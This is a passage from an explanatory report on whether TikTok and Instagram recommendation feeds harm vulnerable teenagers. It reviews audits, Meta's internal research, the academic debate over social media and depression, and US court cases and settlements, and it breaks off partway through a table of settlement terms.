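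The share of mental-health videos dropped sharply on the second day for avoidant and passive accounts, and then stayed low. Jamie and colleagues stress that it never reached zero, and conclude that a single search has a lasting effect. This conclusion is less certain, because the model mislabelled some videos. When a person checked 100 videos, more than a third of those the model had labelled as mental-health content were about something else. If that held for the whole audit, roughly one in nine unrelated videos was labelled as mental-health content, which could account for most of the 11% to 13% share on avoidant accounts. Such errors can't explain the large gap between avoidant and engaged accounts.

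The loop therefore seems to depend on the user's attention, and someone can weaken it by scrolling past. But people in distress are probably the least able to do that consistently.

### Audits with children's accounts

Amnesty International has audited TikTok twice using accounts registered as 13-year-olds. One audit, *Driven into the Darkness* (2023), used 40 automated accounts, half in the United States and half in Kenya. TikTok disabled nine of the Kenyan accounts early, leaving 31 to analyse. Each account watched videos for just under an hour a day for ten days. Some rewatched any video whose description contained one of 150 terms related to mental health, some rewatched videos on general subjects such as pets and travel, and some did both.

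On American accounts that rewatched only mental-health videos, such videos grew to between 40% and 55% of the feed from the fifth to the eighth day. Reviewers examined 540 videos shown to accounts interested in mental health and classed 17% of those from the first day as potentially harmful, compared with 44% of those from the tenth. On accounts with only general interests, less than 10% of the feed was about mental health.

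In Amnesty International's review of 540 videos, nearly half of those classed as potentially harmful showed people describing their own anxiety, depression or self-harm without romanticising it. Amnesty counted these videos because a feed full of them could make a struggling child worse. About 4% of all 540 videos glamorised, trivialised or encouraged self-harm, suicide or depression.

Two results suggest that the loop has limits. Mental-health videos made up at most 1.4% of the feeds of accounts that rewatched both mental-health and general videos. A child with many other interests may therefore see much less of this content than one who watches little else. Halfway through the audit, some accounts switched to rewatching only videos with terms linked to overt depression or self-harm. The share of mental-health content in the American accounts' feeds then fell, because fewer than 1% of recommended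 videos had those terms. In this test, the feed had narrowed without becoming more extreme. However, the automated accounts may have missed some of the worst videos, which often have no descriptive text.

Feeds shifted towards videos about mental-health struggles faster when people ran the accounts. On three accounts run by researchers in Kenya, the Philippines and the United States, 57% to 72% of videos were about these struggles after 3 to 20 minutes.

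Amnesty International's *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) repeated the manual test in France with three accounts. Sad videos appeared in all three feeds within five minutes, before the researchers had shown any interest in them. After the researchers spent 15 to 20 minutes rewatching such videos and skipping the rest, the feeds were almost entirely about mental health, and up to half the videos were sad or depressive. Videos expressing suicidal thoughts appeared in two of the feeds within 45 minutes and in all three within three hours.

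The researchers then copied parts of one account's viewing history to new automated accounts. They used 12 automated accounts in total, some of which had watched only harmless videos for comparison. When sad or depressive videos made up 4.9% of the copied history, they made up almost 13% of the recommendations that followed. When they made up 7.6% of the history, they made up 16% of the recommendations. These figures may overstate the system's sensitivity, because the original account had skipped most other videos, which made its interest in sad ones stand out. Videos about self-harm and suicide also led to more of the same, though less strongly.

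The most alarming percentages come from *Pervasive-by-design* (2025), a report by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity that campaigns for stricter regulation. The foundation's researchers used accounts registered to a 15-year-old girl, which they had already used to look at posts about suicide, self-harm and depression. In May and June 2025, they watched the videos each platform recommended, one after another. They classed 97% of 300 videos on Instagram Reels and 96% of 342 on TikTok as likely to be harmful.

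These numbers don't describe an ordinary teenager's feed, and the Molly Rose Foundation doesn't claim they show what a typical child with these interests would see. Most of the Reels were counted as harmful because of the effect they might have in large numbers, and would not have been alarming individually. The test is more useful as a check on safeguards, because an account like this should have reached any effective limit on how much despairing content a 15-year-old could receive.

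Surveys show that real teenagers see such material too. The Independent's *Half of girls exposed to harmful content online* (2025) reports a Molly Rose Foundation survey of nearly 2,000 young people, in which half the girls had seen posts about subjects such as self-harm, suicide and eating disorders in a single week. Teenagers were twice as likely to see "high risk" content on TikTok and X as on other major platforms. In the foundation's later survey, *Is the Online Safety Act reducing teens’ exposure to harmful content?* (2026), 34% of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen high-risk content. These figures rely on teenagers' memory and judgement, and they don't show how much of the material came from recommendations rather than from friends or searches.

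### Body image on Instagram and TikTok

Unlike outside auditors, Meta has the data to compare what different teenagers actually see. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (October 2025) described an internal study that made this comparison. Meta's researchers used "eating disorder adjacent" for posts that prominently displayed certain body parts, judged body types or related to disordered eating and negative body image.

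Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year about how they felt about their bodies after using Instagram, then sampled the posts they saw over three months. Among the posts seen by the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies, 10.5% were eating disorder adjacent, compared with 3.3% for the others. Posts that Meta classed as adult themes, risky behaviour, or violence and suffering made up 27% of what this group saw, almost twice the share for their peers. The journalist 段 reported these figures in a Chinese-language account of a Reuters story.

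Meta's researchers noted that the study showed only a correlation, and that some teenagers may have looked for these posts. Someone who already dislikes their body may pause on posts about thinness, and the ranking system would then show them more. The posts may also cause the dislike, and both could happen to the same person. A randomised experiment that showed some teenagers fewer such posts could separate these explanations.

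Even with that question unanswered, the study shows that the teenagers who felt worst saw about three times as much of this material. Because these were real teenagers, the result is harder to dismiss than one from automated accounts, whose behaviour the researchers chose.

Boys and young men more often worry about being too small than about being too fat. *The Body as Status* (Curry, Chu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,210 fitness-related TikTok videos. Sixteen specialists, including clinical psychologists and body-image researchers, rated how much each video might harm the body image of an impressionable young man, from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). Videos showing bodybuilders had a mean rating of 3.01, compared with 2.34 for videos showing average bodies. The videos rated most harmful also drew the most views, likes, comments and shares.

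An engagement-optimised ranking would tend to favour such videos. But the researchers found them through keyword searches, so the study doesn't show what TikTok recommended to anyone. High view counts may partly result from recommendations as well as lead to them. Videos about supplements and steroids were an exception to the pattern, because specialists rated them among the most harmful but they had the lowest average engagement of any theme. Raters often disagreed on how harmful a video was. Two of the paper's authors have testified as expert witnesses on related subjects.

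### Vulnerable adults

Adults can be vulnerable too, but researchers have studied their feeds much less than those of under-18s. According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, Instagram in 2021 recommended pro-anorexia and pro-bulimia accounts to both adult and teenage test accounts that had shown an interest in getting thin.

In an interview for a 2023 Amnesty International report, "Luis", a 21-year-old student in Manila with bipolar disorder, estimated that about 80% of his TikTok feed related to mental health when he felt low. He said that a video that caught his attention would return "even if you don’t like it". His feed also lagged behind his moods, so he still got depressing videos on days when he was happy. Seven other young adults, also interviewed in the Philippines, described groups of videos that had affected their wellbeing, on subjects including body image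 and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

These are people's own accounts of their feeds, and nobody checked them against viewing records. But Luis's experience of a lagging feed is what one would expect from a system that predicts today's interests from last week's behaviour. The lag may be a particular problem for people whose conditions come and go.

Platforms also limit some protections to teenagers. A 25-year-old recovering from an eating disorder doesn't get Instagram's default settings for under-18s, and would have to find and change the relevant settings themselves.

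### How well do the companies' replies hold up?

TikTok told European regulators that it takes measures to prevent its feed from showing "concentrated content" on topics such as weight loss, sadness and loneliness. It also lets users reset their feeds and directs some searches to sources of help. In its French tests, Amnesty International found no sign that anything interrupted the stream of depressive videos. TikTok did not reply to those findings before publication. Dittmer (2026) reports in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that the European Commission also judged these measures ineffective in preliminary findings of November 2026, which TikTok called "fundamentally inaccurate".

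One result in TikTok's favour is that the French feeds responded less to videos about self-harm and suicide than to sad ones. This may be because TikTok's moderation works better on content that breaks its rules, or because there are fewer such videos to recommend. Either way, removing individual videos does little about those that look harmless but become a problem in large numbers.

Meta said it disagreed with the Molly Rose Foundation's findings and "the limited methodology behind it", according to V2 Radio's *TikTok and Instagram accused of targeting teens with suicide and self-harm content*. It pointed to Teen Accounts, a set of default protections that Instagram introduced in September 2024. Meta is right that an account trained on such content can't show what most teenagers see. But the foundation had run a similar test in 2023, before Teen Accounts, which allows a rough comparison:

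| Recommended Reels that | 2023 (100 videos) | 2025 (300 videos) |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted or glorified suicide or self-harm | 13% | 8% |
| Referred to suicidal or self-harm thoughts | 55% | 44% |
| Expressed intense depression or despair | 99% | 97% |

Chance could explain the drops in the first two rows, because the earlier test included only 100 videos. Despairing videos, the largest category, were about as common in both tests. Instagram made more progress on search. Users could no longer search for any of the hashtags that the foundation had studied in 2023.

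Other tests of Teen Accounts had similar results. Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds* reports that Instagram recommended content about body image and disordered eating to four of five new test accounts within two weeks. A report by the former Meta employee Arturo Béjar and four nonprofit groups called Instagram's safety measures "woefully ineffective", according to AP News' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises* (2025). All of these groups campaign against Meta's practices, and Accountable Tech's five accounts are too few to estimate how often the protections fail.

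Responding to the story about its internal study, Meta said the research showed its commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that it was working to keep what teenagers see within the standard of a PG-13 film. That standard may remove some explicit posts, but the eating-disorder-adjacent posts did not break Instagram's rules. Film ratings also apply to one film at a time, so they don't address what happens when a tenth of someone's feed is about bodies.

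Asking users what they want may not solve the problem either. Before new British rules took effect in 2025, both platforms began letting teenagers say whether recommended videos interested them. The foundation's researchers could say yes to videos about suicidal thoughts and hopelessness, and the platforms then promised more of the same for 30 days. Ranking by stated preference usually relies on people asking for what is good for them, which someone in a crisis may not do.

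### From exposure to injury

The audits provide good evidence that TikTok's feed responds to attention by supplying more of the same kind of material. Because they used automated accounts, they don't directly measure whether that material harms viewers. To show that a feed harmed someone, researchers would need evidence that the extra harmful material it supplied left that person worse off.

They may also exaggerate the loop, because few real people watch every relevant video and skip everything else. But real users also like, save, comment and follow, which gives the system more signals than watch time alone.

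The death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl, in 2017 is the best-known case in which an official inquiry linked exposure to harmful content with actual harm. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Suicide and self-harm content still recommended at industrial scale* recounts that the court at her 2022 inquest heard she had seen 2,100 posts about suicide, self-harm and depression on Instagram in her last six months. That was roughly 12 a day, and about 13% of the 16,000 posts she viewed there. The coroner found that harmful content on social media had contributed to her death in a "more than minimal" way.

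That share is well below what the engaged accounts got in most of the audits, although the researchers and the inquest may have classified posts differently. It suggests that a feed doesn't have to be full of harmful material to be dangerous to a depressed teenager.

A Meta representative told the inquest that the content was "nuanced and complicated", and that people with suicidal thoughts should be able to express themselves online. This is a reasonable argument for letting people post about their feelings, but a much weaker one for recommending those posts to a 14-year-old who has already seen hundreds.

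A coroner in England establishes how someone died and can't decide who is legally liable. The foundation therefore overstates the finding when it describes the inquest as the first time that social media platforms were held directly responsible for a child's death. A coroner also examines one life in detail, so the finding is persuasive about Molly Russell but doesn't show how many others saw similar posts and came to no harm.

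Broader evidence is less direct. Molly Rose Foundation researchers cite a British study that found suicide-related internet use in 24% of suicides among people aged 10 to 19. That figure includes searches and forums as well as feeds, and it doesn't prove that the internet use contributed to the deaths. They also cite a systematic review that found both harmful and protective effects of viewing self-harm content online, though the harmful effects predominated. Removing every post about distress could therefore cut people off from others who understand them.

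Better evidence may already exist inside TikTok. According to an internal review first reported by Bloomberg, TikTok had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that the group included Chase Nasca, an American 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Such tests are routine, but this one left vulnerable children without a protection that TikTok had already built. If TikTok assigned people to the group at random, its records could show how much the changes reduced exposure. Linking those records to surveys or health data, with users' consent, could also show whether the people who got the changes were better off.

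## Does social media harm children and teenagers, and is the feed to blame?

Psychologists have argued for years about what social media does to teenagers in general, including those who were not already in distress. Jonathan Haidt of New York University, author of *The Anxious Generation* (2024), believes it has harmed millions of them and helped cause a rise in depression. Candice Odgers of the University of California, Irvine, and Andrew Przybylski of the University of Oxford think such claims go well beyond the evidence. Most of the studies they argue about measure social media use as a whole, so any harm could come from the feed's ranking, from private messages or from staying up late.

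### Why age might matter

Teenagers care a great deal about what their peers think of them, and their self-control is still developing. Crone and Konijn (2018), in *Media use and brain development during adolescence*, argue that this combination may make them react strongly to emotional media. A 13-year-old may mind missing out on a group chat more than an adult would, and find it harder to put the phone down.

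*Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback* (Da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) applied a model of learning from likes to more than 1.6 million Instagram posts by 16,613 users and found that adolescents responded more strongly to likes than adults did. In an experiment with 194 people, a drop in likes also lowered adolescents' mood more than adults'.

Younger teenagers may have fewer ways of handling conflict online and a less settled sense of who they are, according to *Bidirectional Associations of Adolescents’ Momentary Social Media Use and Negative Emotions*. They have also had less practice at spotting an edited photograph or a sales pitch. Sleep is another concern, because pupils who scroll late still have to get up for school.

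Brain research suggests that no age is ideal for introducing social media. Brain regions involved in social life develop from about age 9 until the early to mid-20s, according to the 2026 review *Aligning social media design with adolescent brain development*.

Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022), in *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media*, used a yearly British survey of social media use and life satisfaction to look for ages when young people are more sensitive to social media. Among 17,409 people aged 10 to 21, using social media more than was usual for them predicted lower life satisfaction than usual a year later for girls aged 11 to 13, for boys aged 14 and 15, and for both at 19.

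These effects were small, and for most ages there was no clear link. Among 12-year-old girls, one standard deviation of extra use predicted life satisfaction about 0.12 standard deviations lower. Lower satisfaction also predicted slightly more use a year later, regardless of age or sex.

The exact ages are somewhat uncertain, because the confidence intervals for girls aged 13 and 14 overlap. Puberty doesn't easily explain the sensitivity at 19, which seems more likely to come from leaving home or starting work or university.

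### Small correlations and doubled risks

The two sides often describe similar correlations very differently. An influential analysis of 226 studies, by Jeff Hancock and colleagues, found a correlation of only 0.01 between social media use and a broad measure of wellbeing, but 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety (discussed in Haidt and Rausch, 2026, *Social media is harming adolescents*). Even a correlation of 0.13 means that social media use accounts for less than 2% of the variation in depression.

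Haidt and Rausch prefer to compare heavy users with light ones. In a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. Among girls, the ratio was 2.65.

Heavy social media users can have twice the risk of depression even when the correlation between heavy use and depression is small. In a hypothetical school of 1,000 pupils, 250 are heavy users and 50 of them (20%) are depressed. Of the other 750, 75 (10%) are depressed. The heavy users have twice the risk, but the correlation is 0.13. *Two common practices that minimize evidence of risks* argues that researchers who report only correlations hide the risk to heavy users. That criticism is fair, but neither figure shows whether heavy use causes depression or depression leads teenagers to use social media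 more.

Orben and colleagues found that people aged 16 to 21 who used social media very little or very heavily were less satisfied with their lives than moderate users. Younger adolescents didn't show this pattern.

### Which comes first?

Studies that follow the same teenagers for years can show whether heavy use or depression tends to come first. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) describes a University of Manchester study that followed 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years. The study found no evidence that heavier social media use increased anxiety or depression a year later, in boys or girls.

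A five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents reached a different result. In mid-adolescence, compulsive use and depressive symptoms seemed to reinforce each other, especially among girls, according to *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike* (Dolan, 2026). The study found no such cycle for anxiety. Its results may differ from earlier ones partly because the researchers measured compulsive use, which is not the same as heavy use. The *JAMA* study of American children also linked suicidal behaviour to addictive use but not to total screen time.

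Odgers has tracked thousands of 10- to 14-year-olds since 2008, using their phones, school records and sleep data. According to Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*, she says that depressed girls use social media more, but that using it doesn't seem to predict later depression. Haidt and Rausch cite several studies in which it does, including one of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15.

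Together, these studies make it hard to argue that influence runs only one way. But a survey taken once a year will miss a bad month that follows a cruel comment, and it can't rule out a third cause, such as trouble at home, that changes both use and mood.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, then reached other American colleges in stages before opening to the public in September 2006 (Medical Xpress, 2022). *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) uses this staggered rollout to estimate Facebook's effect, comparing colleges that had just gained access with colleges still waiting.

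Suppose the share of students with anxiety rises from 10% to 13% at a college that gets Facebook, and from 10% to 11% at one that doesn't. The method attributes the first college's extra two percentage points to Facebook. This is valid only if anxiety would have risen by the same amount at both colleges without Facebook.

Braghieri and his co-authors found that students' mental health got worse after Facebook arrived, and that more students said poor mental health had affected their academic work. The Times of Israel's *Facebook directly linked to decline in mental health, new study says* reports that students were 20% more likely to suffer from anxiety. Based on additional tests, Braghieri and his co-authors think Facebook encouraged students to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

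This is some of the best evidence that social media can harm young people's mental health. It covers whole colleges, so it includes effects on students' social lives that an experiment on individuals would miss. Few students in 2004 could have expected Facebook to make them anxious. But the students were young adults, and Facebook was a much simpler service then.

Other researchers have studied the spread of fast internet connections in the same way. Haidt and Rausch describe studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States that found worse mental health afterwards, mostly among young people and especially among girls and women. Fast internet also brings games, films and online shopping, so these studies are weaker evidence about social media than the college study.

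### Experiments in using less

Researchers can test cause and effect more directly by randomly assigning some people to cut down or quit. The results depend a good deal on which experiments are in the average:

| Experiments | Outcome | Average improvement (s.d.) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 reviewed by the psychologist Chris Ferguson | Mixed measures of wellbeing | 0.09 (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.20) |
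| From Ferguson's set, shorter than a week | Mixed measures of wellbeing | −0.18 |
| From Ferguson's set, longer than a week | Mixed measures of wellbeing | 0.16 |
| 32 in a 2025 review | Depression | 0.19 |
| 32 in a 2025 review | Anxiety | 0.28 |

Haidt and Rausch think short breaks cause something like withdrawal, which hides the benefits of longer ones. That is plausible, but dividing up experiments after seeing their results can turn up chance patterns. In *A Response to Jonathan Haidt's Response*, Jané (2024) accepts some of Haidt and Rausch's points but says they misunderstood how to combine studies in their earlier re-analysis of Ferguson's data.

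People who volunteer to give up social media know they have done so, and many expect to feel better. Some studies also lack a randomly assigned comparison group. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues (2025) reported that young adults' depression symptoms fell by 24.8% and anxiety symptoms by 16.1% during a week's break. But they did not assign people to the break at random, and participants spent slightly more time on their phones that week, as The Star noted in *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025).

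Four experiments by researchers at Carleton University in Canada, with more than 870 young adults, found no benefit from limiting social media use to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Most participants broke their limits, even with daily reminders (Dolan, 2026, *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*). In the first three experiments, participants started at nearly three hours a day, and those with a limit cut their use by only about 12 to 29 minutes. The results show that telling people to use social media less is a poor treatment, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if people actually cut down to half an hour.

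People who are already struggling may benefit more from cutting back. Haidt and Rausch describe an experiment with 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25, in which those who limited their social media use to an hour a day for three weeks became less depressed and anxious than the comparison group.

Most of this evidence comes from adults, and many of them are students. Odgers said in a talk in April 2026 that no study had tested whether removing social media improves teenagers' mental health. Several projects have begun to fill the gap:

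- The British government commissioned Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), a study based on interviews with people aged 13 to 17 who tried restrictions at home. The pilot lasted a month and involved 309 households, according to ICT Business' *UK Teens See Wellbeing Benefits from Social Media Restrictions*. Teenagers tried a 15-minute daily limit per app, a curfew from 9pm to 7am, or the removal of some apps, and all three groups reported better sleep and concentration. These are impressions, not measured effects.
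- The IRL Trial in Bradford, England, plans to assign 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 either to an app that caps their social media use for six weeks or to no limit. NIHR ARC Yorkshire and Humber set the full launch for autumn 2026. The trial will measure anxiety, sleep and bullying.
- *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health* sets out a trial with 80 groups of friends aged 13 to 24, in which whole groups will cut their screen use together for four weeks.

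Assigning groups matters because a teenager who quits alone may lose touch with friends who are still online. *Why Small Experimental Effects of Social Media Use Are Compatible* argues that experiments on individuals therefore reveal little about what happened when a whole generation joined. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the wider effect is large. Australia's ban for under-16s could eventually provide a national test, but Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of under-16s were still using the platforms three months after the ban began.

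### Haidt and his critics

Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that social media harms young people, using seven lines of evidence: accounts from young people; accounts from parents, teachers and clinicians; company documents; correlations; long-term studies; experiments; and studies of Facebook and fast internet. They ask readers to decide what is more likely than not, as in a civil trial, because they think wrongly calling social media safe would be far worse than wrongly making children wait until 16 to use it.

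They conclude that the products are not safe for teenagers today. Separately, they ask whether social media was a major cause of the rise in teenage depression in the 2010s. They consider this harder to prove but likely, given how many teenagers the apps harm now.

One of their calculations shows why they don't regard an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations as small. On a common wellbeing scale, the average score is about 51, the standard deviation is about 7, and a score below 41 suggests depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7% of people fall below 41. Raising everybody's score by 0.22 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points, would cut that share by roughly a third, to about 5.0%. But this assumes that the average effect among volunteers in short experiments would apply equally to everyone, including the most depressed.

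Odgers accepts that many teenagers are struggling but blames other causes. She warned in *Nature* that blaming social media "might distract us from effectively responding to the real causes". In her talk, she said that overdose deaths among American parents more than doubled between 2011 and 2021, and that caregivers' mental health is among the strongest predictors of how children do. She would rather tax the platforms to pay for school counsellors and youth centres.

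Przybylski's objections are mainly about standards of evidence. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared three American reports from 2023 and 2024, by the Surgeon General, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, and the American Psychological Association. The reports shared less than 1% of their sources. The Surgeon General wanted to limit children's access, while the National Academies concluded that research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski also note that teenagers are bad at estimating their own screen time, and that studies struggle to separate the effects of being online from the effects of spending less time asleep or with friends.

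The seven lines of evidence are also less independent than Haidt and Rausch suggest. If the public believes social media is harmful, that belief can affect what teenagers tell pollsters, what parents notice, and how people feel after a week offline. The college study is largely free of this problem, which makes it more valuable than another survey.

Haidt and Rausch's case is strongest on direct harms, such as bullying, sexual extortion and contact from predators. They say they know of no researcher who disputes that millions of teenagers experience these every year. Platformer criticised Odgers for leaving these harms almost entirely out of her talk. Evidence that hours of use barely affect average mood doesn't address the harm to a child who has been blackmailed.

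The critics have a stronger case on the historical question. IISD reports that over the past decade, young people's ratings of their lives fell by almost one point out of ten in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but rose on average in the rest of the world. Social media spread far beyond those four countries, so it can't be the whole explanation. Haidt and Rausch reply that 15-year-olds' life satisfaction fell in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. Other influences also appear to be larger. Among girls in the UK and Ireland, the gain in life satisfaction associated with moving from a low to a high sense of belonging at school is four times the gain associated with moving from high to low social media use, according to CommBox's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026).

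### What Meta's own research found

Documents that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 included a study in which one in three teenage girls said Instagram made their body image issues worse, while 22% said it made them better. Meta objected that researchers had asked this only of girls who already had such issues. The figure therefore shouldn't be applied to all girls, but girls with body image issues are also the ones who most need protection.

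A Meta survey of 50,590 Instagram users in ten countries found that 37% of teenage girls often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26% of all users.

Arturo Béjar, another former employee, released a survey of more than 200,000 Instagram users about bad experiences. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the past week, and 28% said they had seen bullying. Nobody checked these reports against messages, and teenagers may differ in what they count as an advance. But the question covered only seven days, so faulty memory is less of a problem than in most surveys.

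The most disputed study is Project Mercury, in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen asked a randomly selected group of people to deactivate Facebook for a week in 2020. They "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison", according to internal documents quoted by Insurance Journal (2025). School districts suing Meta allege that the company then stopped the research and dismissed the findings as a product of the "existing media narrative" about it. One employee insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison.

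According to The American Bazaar, Meta says it ended the project because the method was flawed and the results were inconclusive. Meta's objection has some merit, since people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it. But the same problem affects almost every experiment of this kind, and Meta was better placed than anyone to run a stronger one. The study also wasn't specifically about teenagers, and the published quotations don't give the size of the effect.

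### How much of the harm comes from the ranking?

The college study shows that social media can cause harm without ranking. Facebook in those years had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of content and no general photo sharing, according to *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023). Students could compare themselves with one another by looking at profiles.

Timing also makes ranking an unlikely explanation for the start of the rise in teenage depression. Haidt and Rausch date the rise to the early or mid-2010s. Facebook already ranked its feed then, but Twitter didn't until 2016, and feeds made up largely of strangers' videos spread even later. Ranking could still have made an existing problem worse.

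Here is how the main kinds of evidence bear on the feed:

| Evidence | Most direct cause | Possible role of ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Worse mental health after Facebook reached colleges | Social comparison | None, as there was no feed of content |
| Better mood after quitting or cutting down | Any part of the app | Unknown, because people lose everything at once |
| Bullying and sexual extortion | Messages and contact with other people | Small, except where apps suggest accounts |
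| Lost sleep | Use late at night | Indirect, if ranking keeps people scrolling |
| Posts that make girls feel worse about their bodies | What people see | Direct, but its size is unknown |

Account suggestions are an important exception because they are recommendations too, though switching to a chronological feed would not change them. Haidt and Rausch say that Snapchat's "quick add" feature helps unknown adults reach teenagers, and in 2022 Snapchat was receiving about 10,000 reports of sexual extortion a month.

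In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 45% of American teenagers said that social media hurt how much they slept. Lost sleep is harder to attribute to the feed, because while a good run of videos can keep someone awake, an argument in a group chat can also do so.

Young adults' regret about a platform doesn't closely match how much it relies on ranking, either. In a poll of Americans aged 18 to 27, 47% wished TikTok had never existed and 34% said the same of Instagram, but only 15% did for YouTube, which also relies on recommendations. The figure was 43% for Snapchat, which many people use mainly for messages. People may regret YouTube less because they value it for music and lessons, or because they mind a ranked feed less when it contains fewer people they know.

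The best evidence against ranking concerns what teenagers see. Meta's internal study found that Instagram showed three times as much eating-disorder-adjacent material to teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies as to other teenagers, and audits show that TikTok's feed gives users more of whatever they pay attention to. Neither the study nor the audits measured how much worse the extra posts made anyone feel. No experiment described here randomly assigned teenagers to a ranked or chronological feed and then compared their mental health.

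Such an experiment would also have to measure what teenagers gain. In a Pew survey, 74% of American teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, 63% said it gave them a creative outlet, and 52% said it made them feel more accepted or supported in hard times. These benefits matter to whether a restriction would leave a particular teenager better off. Haidt and Rausch consider them irrelevant to the separate question of whether the product is safe, because teenagers might say similar things about alcohol.

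Some of those benefits depend on recommendations. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) reviews research suggesting that recommendations can help people learn about mental health and find support, and also research in which users said their feeds made them feel worse. A boy who is the only openly gay pupil in a small school may not know whom to follow, so a chronological feed can't help him much. A recommender can find people like him after he watches a few videos, in the same way it finds more sad videos for someone who is depressed.

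## What have courts and regulators required?

American families who sue a platform over something their child saw there face two legal obstacles. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. The First Amendment protects most of those posts, including many that are bad for a depressed 14-year-old. A family therefore usually can't win damages from an app for recommending a stranger's video about self-harm.

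Lawyers have sued over how social media apps are built, arguing that an app that keeps a child awake until 3am is a defective product, like a car with bad brakes, whatever the child was watching. A federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in 2021. Parents whose sons had died in a speeding car sued Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, and the court let the case continue because it concerned Snap's own design.

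Ranking is harder to classify than a speed filter because it is a design choice about other people's posts. In 2023 the judge overseeing the federal cases ruled feature by feature. She let plaintiffs sue over weak parental controls and accounts that were hard to delete, but held that Section 230 protected endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive use. In 2024 a federal appeals court took nearly the opposite view of recommendations. It held that when TikTok recommended a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old girl, the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 didn't cover it.

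If recommendations count as the platform's own speech, the platform can raise a First Amendment defence. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that choosing posts according to a platform's own content standards is protected expression. It left open whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to what users do. An engagement-optimised feed nearly fits that description, though every large platform also applies content rules.

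### The K.G.M. verdict

The Los Angeles trial at which Zuckerberg and Mosseri testified in February 2026 tested the product-design argument. The plaintiff, a young woman known in court as K.G.M., said that Instagram and YouTube had hooked her as a child and damaged her mental health. Meta argued that her problems came from a troubled home life.

In March a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligence and for failing to warn of the dangers. It awarded $6 million, citing designs that kept users hooked, according to KFBK News Radio's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). Meta's share was $4.2 million (70%) and YouTube's was $1.8 million.

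Under California law, the jury had to find it more likely than not that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in K.G.M.'s illness, but not that the apps were the only cause or even the main one. Jurors could believe that her home life also hurt her and still find against the companies. A juror who was 60% sure should side with the plaintiff, while most researchers would call evidence of that strength inconclusive. The 70% figure is Meta's share of the responsibility divided between it and YouTube, not the share of her problems that Instagram caused.

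The verdict is also weak evidence about ranking. The jury judged the apps' design, which combines recommendations with infinite scroll, notifications and likes, and it didn't have to measure how much each feature contributed. Like the coroner's finding on Molly Russell, the verdict concerns one person, and another jury could reasonably reach a different answer about a different teenager.

On 9 June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported. Both companies appealed in July. The appeals will probably focus more on whether the law allowed such a claim than on whether Instagram harmed K.G.M., because appeal courts rarely reconsider a jury's findings of fact.

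### Meta's settlement with the states

State attorneys general also sought a way around Section 230 by suing Meta over its own conduct and statements. Their 2023 lawsuit alleged that Meta designed Instagram and Facebook to drive compulsive use by children, illegally collected data from under-13s and misled the public about safety. Meta failed to get the case dismissed in 2024 and failed to have it decided without a trial in June 2026. In August, an appeals court dismissed Meta's pretrial appeal on Section 230, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026). The dismissal let the case go ahead but didn't settle how far Section 230 protects a feed.

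The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August, and Meta settled eight days later. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The judge approved the deal the same day after questioning the lawyers about its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

Meta will pay the states $12 billion whatever happens. It will pay about $5 billion more, and tighten its limits on teenagers, if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms and comparable payments. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the two stages:

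| | Initial terms | If the rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time limit for under-18s | 2 hours | 1 hour |
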